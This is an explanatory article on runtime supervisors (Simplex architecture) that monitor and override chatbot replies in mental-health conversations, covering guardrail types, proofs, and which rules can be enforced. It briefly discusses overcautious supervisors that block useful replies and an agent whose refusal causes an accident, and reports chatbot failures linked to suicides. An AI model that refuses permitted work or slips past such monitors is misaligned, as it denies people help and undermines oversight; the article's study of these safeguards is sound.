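# Rule-based supervisors that override language models in high-stakes dialogue

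## What a rule-based supervisor is

A rule-based supervisor is a component that reads the conversation between a person and a chatbot and can block, replace or redirect the chatbot's reply when the conversation turns dangerous. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network that writes text one piece (a "token") at a time by assigning a probability to every possible next token. Developers of mental-health and medical chatbots add supervisors because nobody can show in advance that the language model will never write a harmful reply. A supervisor can be much simpler, so developers have some hope of proving things about it. The idea comes from control engineering, where designers pair a complicated controller with a simple one that can take over.

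### Why nobody can verify the language model

Verifying a program means showing, by proof or by checking every case, that it meets a written specification. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) distinguish verification from validation, which asks whether the specification demands the right thing. Only verification can in principle be exact. They also explain why passing tests is not enough. If all we know about a system is that it has run for some number of hours without failing, the chance that it will run as long again without failing is about even. Testing alone would take about 115,000 years to support a claim of one failure per billion hours, the rate expected of airliners.

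Checking a language model's response to every possible message is impractical because the number of messages grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 messages of just twenty tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier that can only query the model from outside must, in the worst case, try them all. The alternative is to analyse the network's internals, but the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) puts the practical ceiling for this at roughly ten million parameters. Above that, verification tools run out of time or return bounds too loose to use, and chatbots commonly run on models with billions of parameters.

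Narrower proofs exist. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) compute guaranteed bounds on the probability that a model's reply to a given prompt will pass a fixed automatic check. Their program explores the tree of possible replies, most probable branches first, and adds up the probabilities of those that pass and those that fail. The unexplored probability is the gap between the two bounds. The program worked on five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. But the bounds apply only to the prompts analysed, which won't include the message a person in distress writes. The check also only approximates harmfulness, which has, in their words, "no complete formal specification", and even unlimited computing power would not solve this second problem.

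The gap matters because some of these conversations involve a risk of suicide. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* conceded that its systems had failed to block some content they should have, usually because "the classifier underestimates the severity of what it's seeing". According to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, one mother is suing OpenAI over the suicide of her daughter, who had confided in ChatGPT that night.

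A wrong answer about medicine can be as serious. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) describes a woman with severe epilepsy who cut her anti-seizure drug from 400 mg towards zero with the chatbot's help. She died of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and her parents have sued. The courts have yet to decide whether the chatbot caused either death.

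### Sorting with a program nobody trusts

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, explains the engineering idea with a sorting problem in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. An engineer has a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify and a slow but verified bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are out of order. The engineer wants the speed of the first program without having to trust it.

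The fast program can access the list only through a small verified object called "permute", which allows it to rearrange the items but not to change, add or delete any. When the program finishes, permute checks in one pass that the items are in order. Meanwhile, a timer runs, set according to the speed the fast program is supposed to have. If the result arrives in time and passes the check, it becomes the output. Otherwise, bubble sort produces the output.

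The output is then always correct. A correct sort of a list *a* is a list *b* that contains exactly the items of *a* and in which b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ. The restriction on the fast program ensures the first condition, and the check ensures the second. Both are necessary. Without the restriction, a program that returned 1, 2, 3 for every input would pass the order check. Checking a thousand items takes 999 comparisons, while bubble sort may need 499,500. The longest possible wait is the timer plus the check plus one bubble sort.

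This argument doesn't depend on how the fast program works. Sha notes that the guarantee holds for any sorter in its place, even a human. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) calls this property "separation". The safety argument depends on the gate, so engineers can retrain or replace whatever is behind it without repeating the argument. This is a large part of the appeal for chatbot developers, who change their language models often.

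The guarantee holds only if faults in the fast program cannot corrupt the checker or the bubble sort, so Sha puts the two sorting programs in separate virtual machines. Bubble sort must also get processor time when it needs it and work despite every fault the designers have assumed possible.

Sha also gives a medical example, which is closer to the subject here. After major surgery, a patient may press a button on an infusion pump for more morphine. Nobody can verify the patient's behavior, yet the whole system has to be safe whatever the patient does. A pump has the advantage that the dangerous quantity is the dose, a number the machine controls.

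### The same parts in a chatbot

Engineers call the general form of this design the Simplex architecture. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it for machines with learned components as long as those components cannot be completely verified. How to apply such ideas to systems driven by language "remains an open question", according to *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026), but the parts of the architecture are easy to match to the parts of such a system.

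| Sorting system | Supervised chatbot |
|---|---|
| Fast sort, unverified | Language model |
| Permute object, which limits what the fast sort can do | Limits on what a reply may contain |
| Check that the list is in order | Checks on the person's message and on the drafted reply |
| Timer | Time limit on the reply |
| Verified bubble sort | Fallback: a fixed script, another model or a person |
| No counterpart | Hand-back to the language model |

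In NeMo Guardrails, a software library from NVIDIA, an input check screens a person's message before it reaches the language model, and can allow, alter or reject it. If the message passes, the model drafts a reply, and an output check screens the draft before the person sees it. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, the result is either an approved response or "a configured safe alternative". *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* describes the same division in a trial of a generative AI version of the mental-health chatbot Woebot. One set of guardrails processed what users typed and steered them back if they went off topic, and another reviewed the model's output.

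When a check fails, the supervisor takes control of the reply from the language model, a step called the takeover. This can happen before the model writes anything. *A Prompt Engineering Framework for Large Language Model–Based Mental Health Chatbots* describes a design in which the system bypasses the language model and routes the person to emergency services if a detector finds suicidal thinking or crisis-level distress. If the output check fails, the system discards the model's finished draft. In both cases, the fallback answers instead of the model.

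*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes a softer variant, in which a small classifier reads each message together with all the earlier ones. A reasoning model then checks whatever the classifier flagged, to separate real risk from figures of speech or memories of a past crisis. If it confirms the risk, the system adds a crisis protocol to the language model's instructions, and the same language model writes the answer. This guided reply may well be kinder than a script, but in terms of the sorting example, the system gives the fast sort a second try with firmer instructions and never runs the bubble sort.

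Bubble sort is done once the list is sorted, but a conversation continues after the supervisor takes over, so someone has to decide when to hand it back to the language model. A supervisor that judges each message in isolation will hand back at the first one that looks harmless, even if its designers never considered when it should.

### An invented conversation

The following invented conversation illustrates these choices. Dana, a fictional user, is talking to a mental-health chatbot late one evening. A turn is one message from Dana and the chatbot's reply.

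In turns 1 and 2, Dana complains of sleeping badly and asks for advice. In turn 3, Dana mentions a recent separation. In turn 4, Dana has forgotten today's antidepressant tablet and asks whether to take two tomorrow. Turn 5 is about trouble at work. In turn 6, Dana says that a neighbour has agreed to keep the dog for good and that it is a relief to have everything settled, which is the indirect sign of suicidal thinking. In turn 7, Dana asks for help wording a warm message to a sister. In turn 8, Dana explicitly mentions thinking about suicide. In turn 9, Dana does not want to ring a helpline, and in turn 10, Dana says the worst has passed and asks to go back to the advice on sleep.

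A supervisor that waits until turn 8 to act leaves turns 6 and 7 to the language model, but acting at turn 6 means treating a remark about a dog as an emergency, which would be wrong for most people who rehome one. Chatbots are known to have trouble with indirect remarks, and *TherapyProbe* (2026) includes euphemisms such as "I'm ready to go home" in its list of their failures.

Professionals would not all pick the same turn either. Areias and colleagues had licensed psychologists mark where risk began in simulated conversations. Among the 426 conversations that more than one psychologist considered unsafe, the psychologists chose the same turn in 61.3% and were more than one turn apart in 25.4%.

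### Rules, classifiers and judges

Developers use "guardrail" for fixed rules, for trained classifiers and for a second language model that acts as a judge. The differences matter when someone claims to have verified a guardrail.

A fixed rule is a condition that an ordinary program evaluates. The most careful attempt to build a mental-health guardrail from such rules comes from Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology settled four checks on a chatbot's reply:

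- In a crisis or a self-harm context, it must include a recognised crisis resource.
- If the person's condition is moderately severe or worse, it must refer them to a licensed professional.
- It must never give a dose or taking-instruction for a medicine it names.
- Where the subject is self-harm or disordered eating, it must not set a numeric target or affirm the behaviour.

The program applies these checks to sixteen facts about the conversation. A solver, software that constructs logical proofs, proved seven properties of the rules, and a separate run covered all 393,216 valid combinations of facts. This verifies, in the strict sense, that the rules will always behave as specified, given the facts.

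The supervisor's weak point is the facts its rules rely on. Exact text matching determines only one of the sixteen, whether the reply contains 988 or 911 (the American crisis line and emergency number). A language model, the extractor, supplies the other fifteen, and Lyu and colleagues write that "Extractor faithfulness bounds the guarantee". If that model finds no crisis in Dana's remark about the dog, the rules will conclude that the reply needs no crisis number, even though they are applied correctly. Bloomfield and Rushby make the same point about self-driving cars, writing that "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model" of the world. They reserve the term "assuredly guarded" for systems whose guards use no machine learning, even to perceive their surroundings. A keyword list would meet that standard but would very likely miss the crisis in Dana's remark.

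Dana's turn 4 shows a different limit. The rule base counts a question about medication quantities as a crisis signal so, read literally, it calls for a suicide hotline in response to a question about a forgotten tablet. That verdict meets the specification, but whether it is good care is a question of validation, which a solver cannot answer.

A trained classifier is a network that has learned from labelled examples to score each text, and it flags any text that scores above a threshold. It has no written rules to verify, but some properties of its scores can be proved. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 toxic texts through a classifier, drew boxes around the points that represent those texts inside the network, and checked whether every point in a box scores above the threshold. The last step of such a classifier is a weighted sum fed into a function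 that only rises, so the lowest score in a box lies at one corner and is easy to calculate. All three classifiers they built failed, despite good test results. The severity of these failures is hard to judge, because nobody can turn a failing point back into a sentence, and some failing points may not correspond to any real message. A pass would have proved only that the network's last step flags every point in the boxes drawn around known examples.

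The judge is a language model that receives the conversation and the rules in plain language and returns a verdict, so the obstacles to verifying a chatbot's language model also apply to it. Lyu and colleagues used one model, Llama-3.3-70B, both as the judge and to supply facts for the rules. The two methods reached the same outcome in 104 of 294 conversations. Of 65 replies that already contained 988 or 911, the judge marked 55 as lacking a crisis resource. When asked separately whether those 55 contained one, the same model identified one in 54. The judge's verdicts were also identical across three runs, which shows that a consistent judge can still be wrong.

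Still, the judge raised fewer false alarms. In the 81 cases where the clinicians saw no breach of the crisis-resource rule, the judge raised 23 false alarms and the verified rules raised 39. Of 50 replies to plainly harmless messages, the judge blocked 4 and the rules blocked 22. Each missed 2 of 13 real breaches, which is too few to compare. The rules raised more false alarms partly because the system assumes the worst when the model supplying the facts cannot determine one. Lyu and colleagues do not consider their system ready for users. Proving that the rules are consistent is worthwhile, but it did not make this guardrail more accurate than the judge.

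None of these guardrails has a one-line definition of success like the one that made the sorting example work, where a list is either sorted or not. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether particular chatbot replies in such conversations were desirable, the clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. Sha advises that machines whose commands have no exact test be checked for whether the resulting state is still within safe limits, but that requires someone who can measure the state and knows the limits. It is not clear what the equivalent test would be when Dana reaches turn 8.

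## The Simplex architecture and what its guarantee depends on

The Simplex architecture has an unverified advanced controller, a verified baseline controller, and a decision module that chooses between them. In the sorting example, a program could inspect the finished list before anyone used it, but a controller that flies an aircraft issues one command after another, and a command that looks harmless now can make a crash unavoidable a few seconds later. The proof of safety therefore has to account for whether the baseline controller could still rescue the system.

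### From factory upgrades to aircraft

Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed the Simplex architecture so that factories and defence systems could change their software without stopping. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose research department had found a better process. The line manager refused to install it because the last attempt to change the control code had halted production and cost thousands of dollars.

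Running several copies of the software and taking a majority vote does not solve this problem. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old copies outvote the new ones, and if they upgrade a majority, any bug in the new version wins the vote. Sha and colleagues instead judged a new controller by its effect on the physical system and kept a trusted controller ready to take over. At demonstrations, they invited the audience to insert bugs into software balancing a hinged pole, and reported that such changes could improve the balancing but not degrade it.

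Danbing Seto, Sha and two co-authors presented the Simplex architecture to control engineers in 1998, and Sha's 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" applied it to aerospace. According to Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues in *ASTM F3269*, researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory applied the term "run time assurance" to the idea in 2013, and the standards organisation ASTM published a first standard for uncrewed aircraft in 2017. The current edition extends the standard to aircraft systems in general (ASTM, 2021).

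In one system already in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on military aircraft, the unverified controller is the human pilot. The system warns the pilot of an imminent impact with the ground and takes control if the pilot does not respond, according to *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a set of recommendations published by NASA.

The ASTM standard supports using supervised functions that have not gone through the usual development checks. In the NASA document, Brat and Pai want those checks to continue, because combining a supervisor with the component it supervises can create new hazards. Their position seems better for chatbots, because when a supervisor misses a crisis, the person receives whatever the language model writes.

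### The proof

The state of a system is everything about it at one moment that affects what it can do next. For a vehicle on a straight road, the state is its position and speed. Some states are failures, such as touching a wall. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to language-model agents. It defines the safe set as the states from which at least one course of action avoids failure forever.

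The recoverable set is usually smaller than the safe set, because it depends on what one baseline controller can do. A car 30 metres from a wall and travelling towards it at 20 metres per second is in the safe set if it can still steer round the wall. If the baseline controller can only brake, the car is outside the recoverable set, because it needs more than 30 metres to stop.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give the exact definition. Write *f*(*s*, *a*) for the state that follows when a controller takes action *a* in state *s*, and β(*s*) for the action that the baseline controller would choose. The recoverable set *R* is the largest set of states that meets two conditions:

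- No state in *R* is a failure.
- If *s* is in *R*, then *f*(*s*, β(*s*)) is also in *R*.

Under the resulting switching rule, the decision module allows an action *a* proposed by the advanced controller only if it can show that *f*(*s*, *a*) is in *R*. Otherwise, the baseline controller acts.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the system starts in *R*. If the decision module lets an action through, it has already checked that the next state is in *R*. If it switches, the baseline controller acts from a state in *R*, so by the second condition the next state is in *R* too. The system therefore stays in *R* at every step, and since *R* contains no failure states, it never fails.

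As with the sorting programs, the argument does not depend on how the unverified part works. If a disturbance such as wind makes the next state uncertain, the check must succeed for every possible disturbance.

In *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, Slagel, White and colleagues used proof-checking software to prove a more realistic version of the guarantee, in which the monitor checks the system only at intervals. To use their result, an engineer has to show that the system starts in a safe state, that it will still be safe and recoverable at the next check, and that the baseline controller can keep it safe from there. While proving that a vehicle would stop before a wall, they found that the proof needed a limit on the time between checks.

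### Braking before a wall

To illustrate the switching rule, suppose a vehicle heading towards a wall can brake at no more than 5 m/s². Phan and colleagues give the stopping distance from speed *v* as *v*²/(2*a*), where *a* is the maximum deceleration. From 20 m/s (72 km/h), the vehicle needs 400/10 = 40 metres to stop. If the baseline controller brakes as hard as possible, the recoverable set contains every state in which the wall is farther away than the stopping distance.

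The decision module checks once a second. At first, the vehicle is 70 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, and the advanced controller proposes to hold that speed for another second. This would leave 50 metres, and the vehicle needs 40 to stop, so the decision module allows it. A second later, the advanced controller proposes the same thing. This would leave only 30 metres, so the decision module hands control to the baseline controller, which brakes and stops the vehicle 10 metres from the wall.

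A simpler check would be whether the vehicle will hit the wall within the next second. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that physical systems have inertia, so a warning one step ahead may come too late. In this example, the simpler check would let the vehicle continue until it was 10 metres from the wall. The vehicle would then brake, but still hit the wall at 17.3 m/s.

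### The Boeing 777 and the morphine pump

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real case. Its normal flight controller is complex and performs well over a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses control laws that Boeing developed for the 747 and that had been in use for more than 25 years when Sha was writing. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the recoverable set, which is the range of states that the secondary controller can keep stable. Sha trusts the older control laws because they are simple, mature and well understood, which is good evidence but weaker than a proof.

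With the morphine pump, the patient is the unverified controller. The pump can refuse any press that would take the dose over a set limit, and its baseline action, delivering nothing, is always available. This guarantees that the dose stays within the limit, but it may leave the patient in pain.

### Three later variants

Black-Box Simplex, designed by Mehmood and colleagues, does not need a verified baseline controller. At each step, the advanced controller proposes a command, and an unverified baseline controller extends it into a complete plan, such as steering a car to the roadside and stopping. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plan would keep the system safe permanently, the module stores it and carries out its first command. Otherwise, the module continues with the last plan that passed.

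The system always has a checked plan in reserve, so the earlier induction still holds. The system does not fail even if both controllers are wrong or the check runs out of time. Neural networks steering simulated F-16s caused a collision when they had direct control, but with the decision module in place, fifteen aircraft crossed a circle while staying 1,500 feet apart.

Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem, which they call transparency. If the advanced controller proposes only recoverable commands and the other components are as good as they could be, the system always carries out its commands. They include this theorem because a decision module could achieve safety alone simply by rejecting every new plan.

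Neural Simplex adds a way to return control to the neural controller. In the original design, the baseline controller stayed in charge permanently after taking over. Phan and colleagues let the neural controller keep running in "shadow mode" after a takeover, proposing actions that the system does not carry out. The system simulates what each action would have done and retrains the neural controller, penalizing actions that would have taken the system out of the recoverable set.

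Phan and colleagues trained controllers for an inverted pendulum in two ways and tested them from 1,000 starting states. Controllers that learned from the baseline controller's corrections proposed an unrecoverable action in every run, while those that learned from penalties for their own bad proposals never did.

Control returns to the neural controller when a simulation shows that doing so will not soon trigger another takeover, or when the system is far enough inside the boundary. Both conditions are stricter than waiting for the alarm to stop, which would let control switch back and forth.

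*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, including Sha, 2026) presents a design for self-driving cars in which the two layers exchange information. When the safety layer rejects an action, it sends the learned layer a list of the constraints the action broke, and the learned layer proposes another action. If that action fails the same check, the safety layer carries out its own verified action. In a driving simulation, cars completed the route in 29 of 39 runs even though the learned layer had missed an obstacle in their lane.

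A guided reply is a similar second attempt. But if it goes straight to the person, it has neither the second check nor the verified alternative, so the theorem does not cover it.

The safety layer can also use the learned layer's lane detection to tell which lane an obstacle is in. If the obstacle is in a neighbouring lane, the safety layer releases the throttle instead of making an emergency stop. Cars with the lane information completed 7 of 10 runs past a harmless obstacle, compared with 1 of 10 for cars without it, because those cars kept making emergency stops. Neither version had a collision.

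Safety engineers normally forbid such borrowing. Bansal and colleagues prove that it preserves the guarantee against missed obstacles if lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other. Borrowing from an upstream component that obstacle detection relies on breaks the guarantee. If that component and the obstacle detector are both faulty, borrowing raises the chance that a fault reaches the car's planner from zero to *f*₁*f*₃, where *f*₁ is the probability that the detector's error would spread to the planner and *f*₃ is the probability that the upstream fault also corrupts the safety layer.

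### How the guarantee fails

The three conditions that the sorting example relied on apply here too. Sha calls them *protection* from faults in the complex component, *timeliness* and *fault tolerance*. The proof also assumes that the designers' model of the system is right, that the decision module can see the true state, and that the system starts in the recoverable set. The vehicle from the earlier example shows what some of these failures cost:

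| Fault | Distance to the wall when braking starts | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 m | 40 m | Stops 10 m from the wall |
| Brakes act 0.8 seconds late | 34 m | 40 m | Hits the wall at 7.7 m/s |
| Wet road cuts maximum braking from 5 to 3 m/s² | 50 m | 67 m | Hits the wall at 10 m/s |
| Vehicle starts 30 m from the wall | 30 m | 40 m | Hits the wall at 10 m/s |

On the wet road, the decision module applies its rule correctly, but the vehicle still crashes because the rule contains the wrong braking figure. For simple systems, mathematical methods give an estimate of the recoverable set that is never too large. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that when such methods are impractical, a neural network can estimate the set, but they advise certifying the network somehow before relying on it.

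Late switching has caused crashes, though only in simulation. *SOTER* (2018) reports 104 hours of simulated drone flight in which the safe controller took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times. The drone also crashed 34 times. In every crash, the decision module had switched correctly, but the computer did not run the safe controller soon enough. The developers believed that an operating system with guaranteed timing would prevent these crashes.

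Sometimes no recoverable state is left, as when the vehicle starts 30 metres from the wall. Braking still helps, but the proof no longer applies. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the standard addresses this by requiring designers to check in advance that every condition in which the complex function will operate is covered by a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the system safe. If either is missing, designers must build it or forbid operation in that condition.

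A shared sensor can make both controllers fail at once. If they both rely on one camera to detect the wall and the camera misses it, neither will brake. Brat and Pai therefore recommend that whatever disables the main function should not also disable the monitor or the fallback.

Rapid switching between controllers can also make the system unstable, even if each controller is stable by itself. The usual fix is to make the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it away.

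Finally, the decision module may be wrong. The proof for Black-Box Simplex holds even if both controllers are faulty, but only if the decision module never accepts an unsafe plan. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the ASTM standard requires the monitor, the switch and the recovery function to have the level of assurance that the complex function would have needed by itself. Adding an untested monitor therefore does not help to certify an untested controller.

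### A guarantee about what the chatbot sends

A supervisor between the language model and the screen controls every word the chatbot sends, so the Simplex proof works very well for rules about those words.

Suppose a chatbot must never send a phone number that is not on an approved list. The state is the text of all its replies so far, and a failure is any text that contains an unapproved number. The baseline controller is a fixed reply with no phone number in it. Adding this reply to a text with no unapproved number never introduces one, so every such text is recoverable. The supervisor checks each draft and sends it if it passes, or sends the fixed reply if it does not. By induction, no unapproved number reaches the person.

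Most of the vehicle's problems do not arise with a chatbot. Text has no inertia, so checking the next reply is enough. The model of the system is exact, because sending a reply only adds it to the text. The supervisor can read everything the chatbot has sent. It still depends on Sha's three conditions and on a check that recognises every phone number, including one spelled out in words, but programmers know how to work on those.

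This guarantee concerns what the chatbot sends. It would hold just as well if nobody were reading.

### A guarantee about what happens to the person

People want a guarantee that the person in the conversation will not come to harm. For the same proof to provide it, the state would have to be that person's condition, and nearly every assumption in the proof would then be doubtful.

Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) "assume that the plant states are observable and controllable". Brat and Pai likewise require whatever the monitor watches to be observable. But a chatbot observes only what the person types. When Dana, the fictional user from the earlier conversation, says in turn 6 that a neighbour is keeping the dog, the same words could come from someone moving to a flat that does not allow pets or from someone planning suicide.

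Pandya and colleagues mention the strict way to handle such uncertainty, which is to require that none of the states compatible with what the system has seen is a failure. In Dana's case, the supervisor would have to act on turn 6 as if the worst reading were true. But almost any message could come from a person hiding a crisis, including Dana's first one about sleeping badly, so the supervisor would take over from the language model in nearly every conversation.

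An engineer might accept that tradeoff for a vehicle, because a vehicle that brakes in uncertain situations is at least safe. So many checked plans end with the vehicle standing still because a stopped car stays stopped. Nobody knows of a chatbot reply that is safe in the same way, since Dana's situation can still change after the chatbot has shown a crisis number or stopped replying.

Even for machines, stopping is safe only in some situations. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German cargo drone whose supervisor ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area, so that it never flies over populated areas. Pandya and colleagues give the opposite case, an agent that causes an accident by refusing to steer a fast car as it approaches an obstacle.

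The recoverable set for a crisis script would be the set of people and situations in which the script reliably keeps the person safe. No one has worked out what that set contains, and it may well be empty if the guarantee has to hold whatever else happens that night. Nor can anyone show that a conversation begins inside the set, since some people are already in crisis when they open the app, so the base case of the induction can't be proved. Replacing the script with a human counsellor may be much better for the person, but it would not prove the guarantee either.

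A conversation also lacks a model of the system. For the vehicle, *f* is a formula from school physics, but for a conversation it would have to predict how a particular sentence will change a particular person. A reply also affects Dana only through how Dana interprets it, whereas the brake acts directly on the wheels.

A safety margin can be a count instead of a distance, which might help here. For systems that move in separate steps, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi define it as the smallest number of hazardous states between normal operation and harm. Their example of such a state is a child-proof medicine cap that someone has pushed down but not yet turned. A supervisor could in principle count warning signs in the same way, but the count would be a margin only if everyone who comes to harm first showed those signs where the supervisor could see them. Dana might show no warning signs after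 the remark about the dog.

Pandya and colleagues have gone furthest in applying this theory to language models. In one of their tests, a model advises a driver, so the outcome depends on how a person responds, as it does in a conversation. They define failure by what happens in the world, such as a collision or an empty bank account, and train a monitor and a fallback together by trial and error. This worked better than guardrails that only flag and block. But the training takes place in simulators, where a program can measure every collision, and it only approximates the ideal monitor and fallback, so the resulting guardrail is useful and tested but not verified. To apply the method to conversations with people in crisis, researchers would need to build a simulated person and show that it reacts as real people do.

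The timing of checks also seems different for a chatbot. The computer has plenty of time to check a message before answering, but the supervisor gets new information only when the person writes. If Dana closes the app after turn 7, there are no further checks, but the proof by Slagel and colleagues requires a maximum interval between them.

The language model and the supervisor also depend on the same source, because both read what Dana typed. Separate software protects against some shared errors, but not against ambiguity in Dana's words. Some designs may also use one program to summarise the earlier turns for both the model and the supervisor. If that summary leaves out the dog, it misleads both. Bansal and colleagues rule out this kind of upstream borrowing.

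The decision module is the weakest part because it relies on a crisis detector that nobody has verified in the sense the proof requires. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends that learned components report "unknown" when their assumptions fail, so that later components do not treat a guess as a fact. Chatbot developers could adopt this now if they decide what the supervisor does when the detector reports "unknown".

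If the detector is unreliable, the timing of hand-back can also affect safety. Phan and colleagues can say that it does not, because their decision module will catch the next dangerous action. A detector that missed turn 6 can't be relied on to do that. Returning control when Dana says in turn 10 that the worst has passed would mean relying on that statement and on the same detector. Requiring several calm turns first would stop control from switching back and forth, but it would not show that Dana is safe.

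The aviation rule about coverage applies to chatbots better than the proof does. A developer could limit the chatbot to languages and subjects for which someone has tested both the detector and the fallback. This would keep the system out of conversations for which it has no working supervisor, though it would not guarantee anyone's safety. It would also be unpopular, since much of a language model's appeal is that people can talk to it about anything.

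The morphine pump is a fairer comparison than the aircraft because its guarantee, like the supervisor's, covers what the machine delivers. The pump cannot measure the patient's pain, and a dose within the limit could still harm someone unusually sensitive to morphine. Doctors can rely on the guarantee because they know a good deal about how the dose relates to the danger. A supervisor can limit a chatbot's words just as firmly, but nobody knows as much about how those words relate to the danger for the person reading them.

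## Which limits on a model's replies can be enforced with certainty

A supervisor can guarantee that no unapproved phone number reaches a person, but nobody knows how to guarantee the same for harmful advice. In the early 2000s, computer scientists studied which rules one program can enforce by watching another. Their theory separates the limits a chatbot developer can enforce exactly from those that depend on somebody's judgement.

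### Enforcing a rule by blocking

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that watch each step a program is about to take and stop the program if that step would break a rule. Firewalls work this way. Such a monitor has a record of what the program has done so far, but no information about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances. Schneider showed that it can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

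- Each run of the program obeys or breaks the rule by itself, without comparison with other runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Every run that breaks the rule does so at some definite step.

Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties, such as "the chatbot never names a banned drug". The rule "the chatbot gives men and women the same advice" is not a safety property, because a single conversation does not show what the chatbot would have written to someone else. The rule "everyone who mentions suicide eventually speaks to a counsellor" is not one either, because a counsellor may still join no matter how long the person has waited. In Schneider's example, a seller has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block everything the seller might do except deliver the service, but the seller can still do nothing.

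Adding a deadline to a requirement does not always make it enforceable. "A counsellor joins within two minutes" is a safety property because it fails at a definite moment, but to enforce it a monitor would have to stop time, which Schneider points out is impossible. A monitor can stop the program's own steps, so a supervisor could enforce "the chatbot sends at most three replies before a counsellor joins" by blocking the fourth reply, though this would not make the counsellor join any sooner.

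Blocking more replies than necessary never breaks a safety property, because a chatbot that sends nothing obeys every rule about what it must never send. Schneider warns, however, that an overly strict rule can have serious consequences. A developer's claim that a chatbot never breaks its rules therefore means little unless we also know how often it gives a useful reply.

The monitor must also cover every way the program can act. For a chatbot, these may include speech, links, pictures and words shown on screen while the model is still writing.

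### Holding text back and adding to it

Besides stopping a conversation, a supervisor can hold back a draft, remove parts of it or add sentences. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), call a monitor with these powers an edit automaton. They require it to be *sound*, so that everything it lets out obeys the rule, and *transparent*, so that behaviour that already obeys the rule comes out unchanged. The silent chatbot is sound but not transparent, because it also withholds replies that obey the rule.

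An edit automaton can store the program's actions while the program carries on as if they had taken effect. When the stored sequence satisfies the rule, the monitor releases it. This allows it to enforce some rules that a program may break for a while and then repair. Ligatti and colleagues prove that it can enforce any rule that meets these conditions:

- An endless run obeys the rule exactly when it is in order at infinitely many points along the way.
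- Doing nothing obeys the rule.
- A program can decide whether any finite sequence of actions obeys it.

This class includes every safety property that meets the last two conditions, as well as other rules, such as "a session that does anything must eventually write an audit record".

For example, a chatbot rule might require any reply that names a medicine to end with advice to ask a pharmacist. Once the medicine is named, the reply breaks the rule until that advice appears. A monitor that can only stop the text would have to stop it at the medicine's name, but one that holds the whole draft can wait for the advice or add it.

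Storing actions works only while nobody outside needs to respond to them. As Ligatti and colleagues note, a monitor cannot withhold an email until it sees the reply. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) studies language-model agents, which carry out tasks such as making payments. Ray proves that a gate that must decide before each irreversible action can enforce only safety properties, even if it may substitute one action for another. For example, it cannot enforce the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. The gate can't recall a payment once it is sent, and blocking payments beforehand would also stop those the agent was going to confirm.

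A supervisor can make any edit to the model's draft before the text appears on the person's screen. Once the person can see the text, showing it can't be undone. Displaying words as the model writes them makes a chatbot faster but removes much of the supervisor's control.

These results allow us to sort some rules that developers might want:

| Rule | Can a supervisor enforce it exactly? |
|---|---|
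| Only approved messages go out in the crisis state | Yes |
| A reply that names a listed medicine ends with a fixed warning | Yes, if the supervisor holds the whole draft |
| No reply contains a dose outside this table | Yes, if doses can appear only in a fixed format |
| A counsellor joins within two minutes | No, because the supervisor cannot stop the clock |
| The person eventually speaks to a counsellor | No, because the rule never fails at a definite moment |
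| No reply gives harmful advice | No, because there is no exact test for harmful advice |

The last rule, which forbids harmful advice, has the right form for enforcement, because a violation would occur in a specific message that can't be unsent. But the supervisor has no certain test for harm. Whether "you can skip tonight's tablet" is harmful depends on the tablet, the person and what they asked, so the supervisor needs a judge that can be wrong.

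### The price of a rule about meaning

Ray's theory includes such judges and shows why adding more of them has limited value. For any given information, there is a best possible tradeoff between missed violations and false alarms, and no combination of judges that read the same text can improve on it.

A developer can still get a statistical guarantee through conformal calibration. The developer collects examples of violations and sets the judge's threshold so that the judge will miss, on average, no more than a chosen share of future violations. This works for any judge, provided that future violations resemble the examples.

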